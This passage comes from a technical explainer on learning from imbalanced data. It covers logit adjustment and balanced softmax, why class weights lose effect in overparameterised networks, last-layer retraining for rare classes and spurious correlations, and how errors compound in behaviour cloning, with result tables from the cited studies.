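| Correction (−ln of the share) | +0.01 | +4.61 |
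| Adjusted score | −0.10 | 2.30 |
| Probability if both were equally common | 8% | 92% |

The answer changes from cat to lynx. With two classes, this rule picks the rare class whenever its original probability is higher than that class's share of the data, which is 1% here.

That threshold would also be right if missing a lynx were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but the figure of 99 reflects only how rare lynxes are. If hard braking occurred in one step out of 1,000, the figure would be 999. Menon and colleagues note that the method extends to unequal costs but leave the details to later work. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes an adjustment that can replace the training shares of the classes with any others, by adding the logarithm of each new share. If classes are as common in use as they were in training, the logarithms of the old and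 new shares cancel, and only unequal costs can justify a correction.

The correction can also go into the loss. Balanced softmax, which Ren and colleagues derived independently, computes the probability of class j during training as

nⱼ exp(zⱼ) / Σ nₖ exp(zₖ)

where the sum runs over all classes. The formula supplies the class frequencies, so the network's own scores only have to capture what the image adds. At test time, the counts drop out and the class with the highest score wins. For τ = 1, this is the same as the logit-adjusted loss of Menon and colleagues. It asks for a margin of about ln 100 = 4.6 when an image from a class of 50 competes with a class of 5,000. LDAM's handicap, by contrast, depends only on the size of the correct class.

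Ren and colleagues compared these methods at an imbalance factor of 100. Their ordinary network is stronger than the one Cui and colleagues used, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 45.3% |
| Balanced weights | 78.6% | 42.3% |
| Balanced sampling | 77.8% | 42.6% |
| Class-balanced loss | 78.2% | 44.6% |
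| LDAM without deferred weights | 78.9% | 46.1% |
| Balanced softmax | 83.1% | 50.3% |

Balanced softmax was the only method here to gain about five points on both datasets. Ren and colleagues also tried a version that raises the class counts to the power 1/4, as the margin theory recommends, but it reached only 46.4% on CIFAR-100. They suggest that the bound behind the theory may be too loose to give the best exponent.

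Combining corrections can overshoot. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the same imbalance factor, with each correction added to a data-augmentation method:

| Correction | All classes | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced re-sampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

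Using both gave the lowest average accuracy but the highest accuracy on rare classes. A developer who cares most about a rare class might accept the lower average, although the classifier still got more than two thirds of the rare images wrong.

Rare classes also remain behind frequent ones when the imbalance is much larger. LVIS, a dataset for outlining objects in photographs, has an imbalance factor of 26,148. On its rare classes, a version of balanced softmax raised average precision, a score out of 100 for detection and outlining, from 13.6 to 16.2. Ren and colleagues reached 19.6 by also learning how much weight to give each class, but frequent classes scored 27.5 with that method.

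Logit adjustment assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use, and that the network's probabilities are accurate. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a handful of images rarely covers a class's real variety, so the first assumption is weakest for rare classes. Correcting for frequency can't show the network what a kind of lynx missing from its training images looks like. The second assumption often fails because deep networks are often overconfident. Their scores can be so far apart that a correction of 4.6 changes few decisions, so Menon and colleagues let developers tune τ.

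*Prior2Posterior* (2024) addresses the second problem by measuring how often the trained model predicts each class and correcting for that frequency instead of the class's frequency in the data. The correction raised the accuracy of existing methods in all twelve comparisons on two large image datasets, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The gains are small, but they suggest that a network's learned bias does not exactly match the class counts.

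### Why weights can lose their effect

Class weights matter when a model has to compromise, as the single-parameter policy did between cruising and braking. A deep network can usually classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to compromise. Training then continues to reduce the loss by making the network's output scores larger.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one with the widest gap to the nearest examples. The classifier's parameters grow without limit as this happens. Giving an example a weight of 100 is equivalent to including 100 copies of it, which does not change the maximum-margin boundary because that boundary depends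 only on where the examples lie.

Suppose each picture has two features, x₁ for its resemblance to a cat and x₂ for its resemblance to a lynx. The classifier learns two numbers, u and v, and answers "lynx" if v x₂ is greater than u x₁, or equivalently if x₂/x₁ exceeds u/v. The training set has 100 identical cats at (1, 0) and one lynx at (0, 1) with weight w. Once an example is well classified, its logistic loss is almost exactly e raised to minus its margin. Using that simpler form throughout, the total loss is

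L = 100 e^(−u) + w e^(−v)

If u and v start at zero and gradient descent takes very small steps, then after training time t

u = ln(1 + 100t) and v = ln(1 + wt)

The table gives u/v, the ratio above which the classifier answers "lynx".

| Training time t | Lynx weight 1 | Lynx weight 100 | Lynx weight 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.80 |
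| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.88 |

Every column tends to 1, the maximum-margin boundary, because the difference between u and v settles at ln(100/w), which matters less and less as u and v grow. But Soudry and colleagues found that the distance from the limit typically shrinks only as 1/ln t, which is so slow that weights can still matter at the end of any realistic training run. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) also found that, on separable data, weights affect how fast a linear model converges.

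The theorem covers linear classifiers, but Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weighting also fades in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 pictures of each, and varied the relative weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the proportion had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first compares majority votes of nine networks, which evens out random differences.

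The same happened when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 to settle. In a test closer to the rare-class problem, they removed many of the cat or dog images and weighted the loss to compensate, but the weights failed to restore balanced predictions. A small 2025 replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, had similar results with artificial data and imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10.

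Even with re-weighting, a larger network can make more errors on rare cases. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied rare combinations such as waterbirds photographed on land, when most waterbirds in the training data appeared over water. Once a re-weighted model could fit all its training data, enlarging it further reduced the average error but increased the error on rare combinations. They argue that a large model can classify most birds by the background and memorise the exceptions one by one, which does not help it classify new exceptions.

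Updating the example weights during training, for instance by giving more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss, does not avoid the problem either. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain conditions, such methods end up close to the result of ordinary training. Their proofs cover linear models with more parameters than examples and very wide networks.

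### What restores the effect

Stopping training early preserves some of the class weights' effect, as the first rows of the table suggest. L2 regularisation can also preserve it by penalising large parameters, which stops the scores from growing indefinitely. In the cat and lynx example, a penalty of (λ/2)(u² + v²) with λ = 1 keeps the boundary at 6.0 for a lynx weight of 1 and at 0.47 for a weight of 10,000, however long training lasts. With λ = 0.001, the boundaries are closer together, at 1.8 and 0.69. How much the class weights matter therefore depends on a setting that developers normally choose for other reasons, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose it correctly. They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

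This helps explain why weights improved some of the benchmark results. Cui and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for only 200 passes, and Cao and colleagues used substantial L2 regularisation. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), later theory suggests that when training is limited in length, weights matter through their effect on the margin and through how closely the weighted training data match the test data.

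Changing the loss can make the effect of the weights permanent. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, proposed losses that fall as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. If the loss in the example eventually falls as 1/u and 1/v, the boundary tends to the cube root of 100/w, which is 4.6 when the lynx weight w is 1 and 0.22 when it is 10,000. With such a loss, poorly chosen weights also do permanent harm.

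In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021) multiply each class's score by a different factor. Halving the lynx's factor changes its loss to w e^(−v/2), so v grows twice as fast as u in the long run and the boundary tends to 0.5 for any w. Adding a constant does not have this lasting effect, because a handicap of Δ on the lynx changes its loss to w e^(Δ−v), which is the same as multiplying w by e^Δ. The effect of balanced softmax should therefore also fade if training continues long enough and nothing limits the scores.

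Balanced softmax probably beats plain weights in the benchmarks because of what happens during training. With balanced softmax, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to any one score never exceeds 1, whereas a weight of 100 lets it reach 100. LDAM also fixes the lengths of the feature vector and each class's weight vector, which stops the scores from growing without limit.

Discarding common examples has a more lasting effect than weighting, because it changes which examples determine the boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images from one class clearly changed their networks' predictions. They suggest discarding as an alternative to weighting when the dataset is large enough. Sagawa and colleagues also found that discarding common examples let larger models do better on rare combinations. However, discarding examples loses the information in them. If an hour of driving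 has 36,000 steps and 36 of them are hard braking, balancing the two classes this way would keep only 72 steps.

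## Why does retraining only the final layer help image classifiers, and when does it not?

Cao and colleagues found that ordinary training produced better features than giving rare classes more weight from the start. That suggests the bias against rare classes may lie mostly in the final layer, which is small and takes little compute to retrain. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* by training the final layer separately from the rest of the network.

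### Training the features and the final layer separately

Kang and colleagues ran their main test on ImageNet-LT, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest class has 1,280 training images and the smallest has 5, but the test set has the same number of images for each class. They report accuracy for all classes together and separately for many-shot classes (more than 100 training images), medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and few-shot classes (fewer than 20).

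They first trained whole networks under four sampling schemes. Three of these draw an image from class j with probability

pⱼ = nⱼ^q / Σ nᵢ^q

where nⱼ is the number of images in class j and the sum runs over all classes. Ordinary sampling has q = 1, so the network sees the largest class 256 times as often as the smallest. Square-root sampling (q = 1/2) reduces that ratio to 16, and class-balanced sampling (q = 0) to 1. The fourth scheme, progressive sampling, moves gradually from ordinary to class-balanced sampling during training.

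| Sampling, whole network trained together | All | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.4% | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| Class-balanced | 45.1% | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% |
| Square-root | 46.8% | 64.3% | 41.2% | 17.0% |
| Progressive | 47.2% | 61.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% |

Kang and colleagues then froze the features and changed only the final layer, which holds one weight vector wⱼ for each class. The score for class j is the product wⱼ · z, where z is the image's feature vector. They set these weights in four ways:

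- Classifier retraining (cRT) starts a new final layer from random weights and trains it for 10 passes, sampling all classes equally.
- The nearest-class-mean method averages the features of each class's training images and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average.
- τ-normalisation keeps the trained layer but shortens its longer weight vectors.
- Learnable weight scaling keeps the direction of each vector and learns one multiplier per class, also with equal sampling.

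The next table gives the results with features from ordinary sampling.

| Final layer | All | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the features | 44.4% | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| Nearest class mean | 47.3% | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| cRT | 49.6% | 61.8% | 46.2% | 27.4% |
| τ-normalisation | 49.4% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.7% |
| Learnable weight scaling | 49.9% | 60.2% | 47.2% | 30.3% |

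Every row uses the same features, so the network that recognised fewer than 8% of few-shot images already had features good enough to recognise about 30% of them. All four methods also beat the best result from training the whole network together, though nearest class mean did so only narrowly.

Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison with features learned under the other sampling schemes, and the features learned with ordinary sampling gave the best overall accuracy. This supports the claim that re-sampling a fixed set of images did not improve the features, which is narrower than their suggestion that imbalance may not prevent a network from learning good ones. Even with the best final layer, accuracy on few-shot classes was about half that on many-shot classes. More varied photographs of the rare classes might well have produced better features.

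Retraining more of the network lowered accuracy. With class-balanced sampling, retraining only the final layer gave 49.5% overall, and retraining the last block of layers as well gave 48.9%. Retraining everything gave 46.3%, or 48.8% with a smaller learning rate. Replacing the final layer with a small network of two or three layers also lowered accuracy, by 1.4 to 2.4 points on ImageNet-LT and by 5 to 7 points on iNaturalist 2018, the collection of species photographs. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the features need no further processing. A larger head may instead overfit the few rare images, which balanced sampling repeats many times. If so, the problem could be worse for agents, whose action heads often have many layers.

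Nam, Jang and Lee (2023), in *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification with Stochastic Representations*, repeated classifier retraining on iNaturalist 2018 and raised overall accuracy from 66.5% to 68.3%. They also averaged the network's weights over the later part of training, which usually helps a network generalise. Averaging alone made little difference to overall accuracy and reduced few-shot accuracy, but after they retrained the final layer, the averaged network did better on all three groups of classes. Averaging had therefore improved the features, but the improvement did not show in the accuracy until the final layer was retrained. On few-shot ImageNet-LT classes, the gain was only half a point.

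### How τ-normalisation works

Kang and colleagues noticed that, after ordinary training, classes with more images tended to have longer weight vectors. A longer vector produces larger scores, so common classes win more often. τ-normalisation divides each vector by a power of its length:

new wⱼ = wⱼ / ‖wⱼ‖^τ

When τ is 0, nothing changes. When τ is 1, every vector has length 1, and only its direction matters.

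Suppose the weight vector for cats is (4, 0), with length 4, and the one for lynxes is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1. Changing τ doesn't affect the lynx vector's length, but the cat vector's length falls from 4 to 2 when τ is 0.5, and to 1 when τ is 1. The table shows how this affects the classification of a lynx picture with features (1, 2) and a cat picture with features (1.5, 1).

| τ | Lynx picture: cat score, lynx score | Answer | Cat picture: cat score, lynx score | Answer |
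|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0, 2.2 | Cat (wrong) | 6.0, 1.7 | Cat |
| 0.5 | 2.0, 2.2 | Lynx | 3.0, 1.7 | Cat |
| 1 | 1.0, 2.2 | Lynx | 1.5, 1.7 | Lynx (wrong) |

A moderate τ corrects the mistake on the lynx, while a larger one creates a new mistake on the cat. Kang and colleagues saw the same trade-off on ImageNet-LT, where few-shot accuracy rose quickly and many-shot accuracy fell as τ increased. Because the method changes only the vectors' lengths, it can't help if the lynx vector points in the wrong direction, whereas retraining can also change the direction.

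The best τ on balanced validation images was 0.7 for ImageNet-LT, 0.3 for iNaturalist and 0.8 for Places-LT, a collection of scenes in 365 categories. Kang and colleagues also chose τ using only the training images, for developers who have no validation set. This worked equally well on ImageNet-LT, but on Places-LT it gave a τ of 0.6. Overall accuracy there fell only from 37.9% to 37.4%, but few-shot accuracy fell from 31.8% to 25.3%.

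### When the background gives the answer away

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used a similar method on a different problem, spurious correlations. These are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. For example, in the Waterbirds dataset that Sagawa and colleagues studied, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The background can mislead a network even if neither class is rare, because few examples break the pattern. Of the four combinations of bird and background, the largest has 3,498 training images and the smallest has 56.

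Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy on such data, which is the accuracy on the combination the network handles worst. An ordinary network scored 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The ordinary network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

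Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, first trains the whole network normally and discards the final layer. It then takes images the network has not trained on, keeping the same number from each group, and trains a new linear layer on their features with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. They repeated this last step with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The penalty is important because only about 500 Waterbirds images are left to train a layer with 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

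The next table compares deep feature reweighting with group DRO, which trains the whole network and gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss. Group DRO needs group labels for every training example, while deep feature reweighting needs them only for the held-out data.

| Task and misleading pattern | Ordinary training | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
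| CelebA: hair colour, with few blond men | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: whether two sentences conflict, with "no" or "never" as a clue | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, with mentions of identity as a clue | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Despite these gains, deep feature reweighting lowered average accuracy by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, five on CivilComments and less than one on MultiNLI, when each group is weighted by its share of the training data. Part of that loss is expected, because a misleading pattern still helps the classifier wherever the pattern holds.

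Deep feature reweighting differs from classifier retraining in method as well as purpose. It balances groups instead of classes, uses held-out data instead of the original training images, and discards surplus examples instead of repeating scarce ones. Kirichenko and colleagues consider discarding essential, which fits the evidence that discarding examples has a longer-lasting effect than weighting or repeating them. Classifier retraining stops after 10 passes through the data, which may be early enough to keep much of the effect of balanced sampling.

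### Two conditions for success

A final layer can only combine the features it receives, so retraining it helps only if those features already capture the relevant distinction and the retraining data make clear which features are reliable. Kirichenko and colleagues varied both conditions. They used networks with and without pretraining on ImageNet, a large, general photo dataset, and retrained the final layer on group-balanced sets of either held-out images or original training images.

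| Features and data for the final layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, held-out images | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained, training images again | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Not pretrained, held-out images | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Not pretrained, training images again | 45.4% | 83.4% |

The main problem on Waterbirds was the features, because its training set of about 4,800 images is too small for a network to learn good bird features from scratch. Retraining the final layer on held-out data could not make up for that. On CelebA, the network learned useful features even without pretraining, but retraining the pretrained network's final layer on the original training images instead of held-out ones lowered its score by nearly eight points. The gap was larger on CivilComments, where reusing the training data gave 58.0%, compared with 70.1% for held-out data.

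This is probably because the network has already fitted its training examples and memorised some of the unusual ones, so the classes look easier to separate in the features of those examples than they will be in new ones. In another experiment consistent with this, Kirichenko and colleagues removed all the blond men from the data used to train the features, then included them when training the final layer. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 80.7% to 89.0%, so rare examples can be more useful if a developer saves them for the final layer. Saving examples is harder when a class has only five images, and classifier retraining on ImageNet-LT has to reuse the images that trained the features.

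Retraining the final layer does little when the network's features don't capture the difference between the classes. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and used the vehicle as the label. When each digit always appeared with the same vehicle in training, the network learned so little about vehicles that it could not reliably tell them apart even after retraining. When one training picture in a hundred broke this pairing, retraining worked almost as well as training on vehicles alone. But every picture contained a vehicle, so the network had many more chances to learn what cars and trucks look like than it would have with a class of only five photographs.

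Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used final-layer retraining to measure feature quality. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO reached 90.6%. When the final layer was retrained in the same way for both, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text tasks, none of the special training methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the final layer had been retrained. Group DRO helped mainly by weighting the features better in the final layer.

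The choice of network and its pretraining mattered more. A larger network, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds, partly because the pretraining images include many of the same bird species. The same kind of network scored 94% when only its final layer had been trained on Waterbirds. In a test on satellite photographs, which look very different from ordinary pictures, the highest accuracy achieved on the worst-performing region was only 50.6%. Final-layer retraining also brought little improvement on chest X-rays, perhaps because the original final layer already weighted the features well.

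### What a retrained layer can get wrong

Higher worst-group accuracy does not prove that a classifier has stopped using the misleading feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined this with photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. The researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group, then applied deep feature reweighting.

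| Correct answers | Ordinary training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The retrained classifier missed far fewer cancers, but its false-alarm rate on benign lesions without patches rose from 5.7% to 22.3%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy. The patches still seemed to affect the classifier's answers, since cancers and benign lesions were both easier to classify with a patch than without one. One possible reason, which Le and colleagues did not test, is that the classifier could distinguish pasted patches from real ones.

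Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image activated individual features. Retraining switched off many features that responded only to patches, but it kept some that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. A linear layer can change how much weight it gives such a feature but cannot separate the two things the feature detects. The researchers caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings from one medical dataset may not apply to others.

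Retraining also changes calibration, which is how well a classifier's stated probabilities match the frequency with which it is right. In the earlier example, a final layer retrained on balanced classes gives the photograph a 92% probability of showing a lynx, instead of 10%. If lynxes are still rare where people use the classifier, nine in ten such photographs will show cats. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2021 work on MiSLAS, a two-stage method, showed that this kind of training can improve accuracy while changing calibration. This matters whenever another system acts on the probability, for example by calling a doctor when it exceeds a threshold.

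Deep feature reweighting requires someone to have identified the misleading pattern and labelled the groups. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) retrain the final layer without group labels by giving more weight to examples that the original network predicts poorly. On several image and text benchmarks, they report better results than other methods trained without these labels. The approach relies on the network's mistakes to reveal the neglected group, but mislabelled examples also produce large errors and would gain weight.

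*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* (2025) discusses the surprising finding that retraining the final layer can improve worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data are imbalanced. One hypothesis was that held-out data help by counteracting neural collapse, in which the features of all the training examples in a class bunch together late in training. The paper's experiments did not support this explanation.

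### Classifier retraining in 2026

Terven and colleagues tested whether retraining still helps after a stronger first stage. They trained networks with balanced softmax, which builds class frequencies into the loss, then froze the features and continued training the final layer. Each second-stage batch contained eight images from each of 16 randomly chosen classes, or from all ten classes on CIFAR-10.

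| Training | ImageNet-LT: all | Many-shot | Few-shot | Places-LT: all | Many-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.0% | 68.8% | 22.4% | 21.4% | 39.2% | 6.6% |
| Ordinary, then cRT | 49.4% | 65.2% | 32.5% | 25.9% | 39.0% | 13.7% |
| Balanced softmax | 51.0% | 63.6% | 38.2% | 27.6% | 36.8% | 18.6% |
| Balanced softmax, then retraining | 49.4% | 54.5% | 45.1% | 28.4% | 26.2% | 28.4% |

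The second stage raised few-shot accuracy in all 24 runs, which covered eight combinations of dataset and imbalance with three random starting points each. The size of the gain varied, from 5 to 21 points between runs on the most imbalanced version of CIFAR-10. Retraining also takes little compute. On ImageNet-LT, it updated about two million weights and took 2.8 hours, less than a tenth of the time the first stage took.

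Part of the few-shot gain may come from correcting twice for class frequency. Balanced softmax already makes this correction, and the balanced batches make it again. If the second stage trains until it reaches the lowest possible loss, the score used at test time becomes

zⱼ = ln P(x | j) − ln πⱼ + constant

where πⱼ is again the share of class j in the training data. On a balanced test, the best score would be ln P(x | j) alone. The extra term favours a class with 5 images over a class with 1,280 by ln 256, or about 5.5, even when the picture fits both equally well. A short second stage may not go that far, but the drop of nine points on many-shot ImageNet-LT classes is consistent with an over-correction. Combining balanced re-sampling with logit adjustment had a similar effect on CIFAR-100. On Places-LT, however, overall accuracy rose slightly, so the extra correction was not harmful everywhere.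 Terven and colleagues did not test other losses in the second stage, which would help to show how much of the gain depends on it.

Terven and colleagues also tried supplementing the rare classes with artificial feature vectors near the boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance factor of 100, this reduced few-shot accuracy from 25.1% to 20.7%. The method placed each artificial point between the correct class and the closest competing class. For a rare class, the closest competing class is often a common one, and they think the artificial points pulled the rare class's weights towards that common class.

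More elaborate methods achieve higher overall accuracy. Decoupled Optimisation, a 2024 method that trains different groups of a network's parameters separately, reached 60.4% accuracy on ImageNet-LT overall and 52.2% on its few-shot classes, according to published results compiled by Terven and colleagues. The published methods used different networks and training schedules, so the figures do not show which technique caused the improvement. Terven and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a gain on rare classes should first check how much of that gain simple retraining can provide. Their own experiments, reported in a preprint, covered only ResNets, an older family of image networks, and did not measure calibration or examine features from large pretrained models.

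## What changes when the predictions are actions taken in sequence?

An agent's mistake changes the situation in which it has to act next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. An agent can also pick up misleading clues from its own earlier actions, and it has to carry most behaviours through many steps. High accuracy on recorded examples is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a classifier.

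### How mistakes accumulate

Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with its demonstrator on a share ε of the recorded steps. If the steps were unrelated, like separate images, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that an agent can do far worse. For example, one steering mistake may leave a car at an angle that no demonstrator recorded, so the policy has no examples of what to do there.

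Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over T steps. The chance of making any mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, the worst outcome is to pay the full cost at every remaining step, which adds at most T. So for a policy π and an expert π*,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

At ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. With ε = 0.0001, we would expect 0.06 mistakes on 600 unrelated images, while the bound for the drive allows an extra cost of 36. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound. The total cost cannot exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit on the extra cost as roughly the smaller of T and T²ε.

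Some problems do show this quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The program learns from correct sequences but must use its own previous predictions when tested. For 600 steps and ε = 0.0001, the paper's formula gives about 17 mistakes.

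Errors grow more slowly when they are easy to correct. Suppose the policy has an error rate of ε in the states it reaches itself, and one mistake adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε. The value of u is small for a slight drift in a wide lane but can be very large for a failure to brake. Measuring or reducing ε requires data from the states the policy reaches. DAgger, a training method from Ross and colleagues, collects this data.

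Accumulated errors can also make rare behaviours necessary more often. A policy that drifts too close to the car in front will have to brake hard more often than the demonstrators did, and from distances that don't appear in their recorded driving.

### When longer sequences need no more data

Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how much reward a policy loses after training on n demonstrations with the usual logarithmic loss. They assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the learner chooses among M policies, one of which is the expert's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

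reward lost ≤ 8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

where R is the most reward that a whole episode can bring. The number of steps does not appear.

The proof is based on whole episodes. The policy and the expert encounter the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that the policy departs from the expert while acting equals the chance that it would disagree somewhere in a recording of the expert. The logarithmic loss adds up over the whole recording, so training reduces this chance directly, at a rate of about 1/n. A departure reduces the total reward by at most R, however early it happens.

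This result is consistent with the quadratic bound. Under these assumptions, enough demonstrations make the error rate per step so low that longer episodes do not increase the loss relative to R. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as most networks do, because otherwise ln M grows with episode length. If every step can earn a reward, R also grows with length, so the loss grows linearly. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer episodes did not increase the loss as a share of the possible reward.

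Human drivers do not always react in the same way, and when an expert's actions vary, the guaranteed bound on loss may shrink only as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Reducing it to a tenth would then take 100 times as many. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which may be false, for instance if a driver responds to a siren but the car has only cameras. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), errors can then grow with the length of the sequence again. Other methods can in principle do better than ordinary training, but there is a fundamental limit to how much efficient algorithms can gain.

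The guarantee is also weak for rare emergencies. Suppose a safe trip is worth 1 and a crash 0, the expert never crashes, and there are a million possible policies. With δ = 0.05, 14,000 recorded trips are enough to guarantee a crash rate of at most about 1%, whether a trip lasts a minute or an hour. But if one trip in 1,000 contains an emergency, a policy that crashes in every emergency crashes on only 0.1% of trips, which is within that limit. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% *in emergencies*, the same formula requires 14 million trips.

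### Why continuous actions are harder

Both bounds depend on the policy choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. That is reasonable for discrete actions such as key presses, but not for continuous ones such as steering, where a policy that is always off by a hundredth of a degree never matches the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get arbitrarily close to a smooth function and still have an error rate of 100% by this measure, in which case ε = 1 and the quadratic bound is useless.

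They also prove that small deviations can grow exponentially. In the problems they construct, the error while acting for T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The error grows this way even though the expert is smooth and predictable, and disturbances die out by themselves if nobody touches the controls.

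The difficulty arises because the learner does not know exactly how the system responds. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two possible systems, each with its own expert, and give the learner too little data to tell which one it faces. Each expert's corrections stabilise that expert's system but destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates the corrections closely will destabilise one of the two. In their simulation, ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors, and over time even leaving the controls alone did better than any of the learned policies.

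This is a worst case. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions but showed no such growth. The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state and add, if anything, the same random noise in every state. It does not apply if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that adding noise to the expert's actions during recording can provide this coverage, because the recording then includes the expert's corrections.

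Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before taking another. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested it on two simulated robot tasks with an unlimited stream of new demonstrations. Policies that predicted one action at a time almost always failed, while those that predicted 25 at a time worked. A shortage of data therefore cannot explain the failures.

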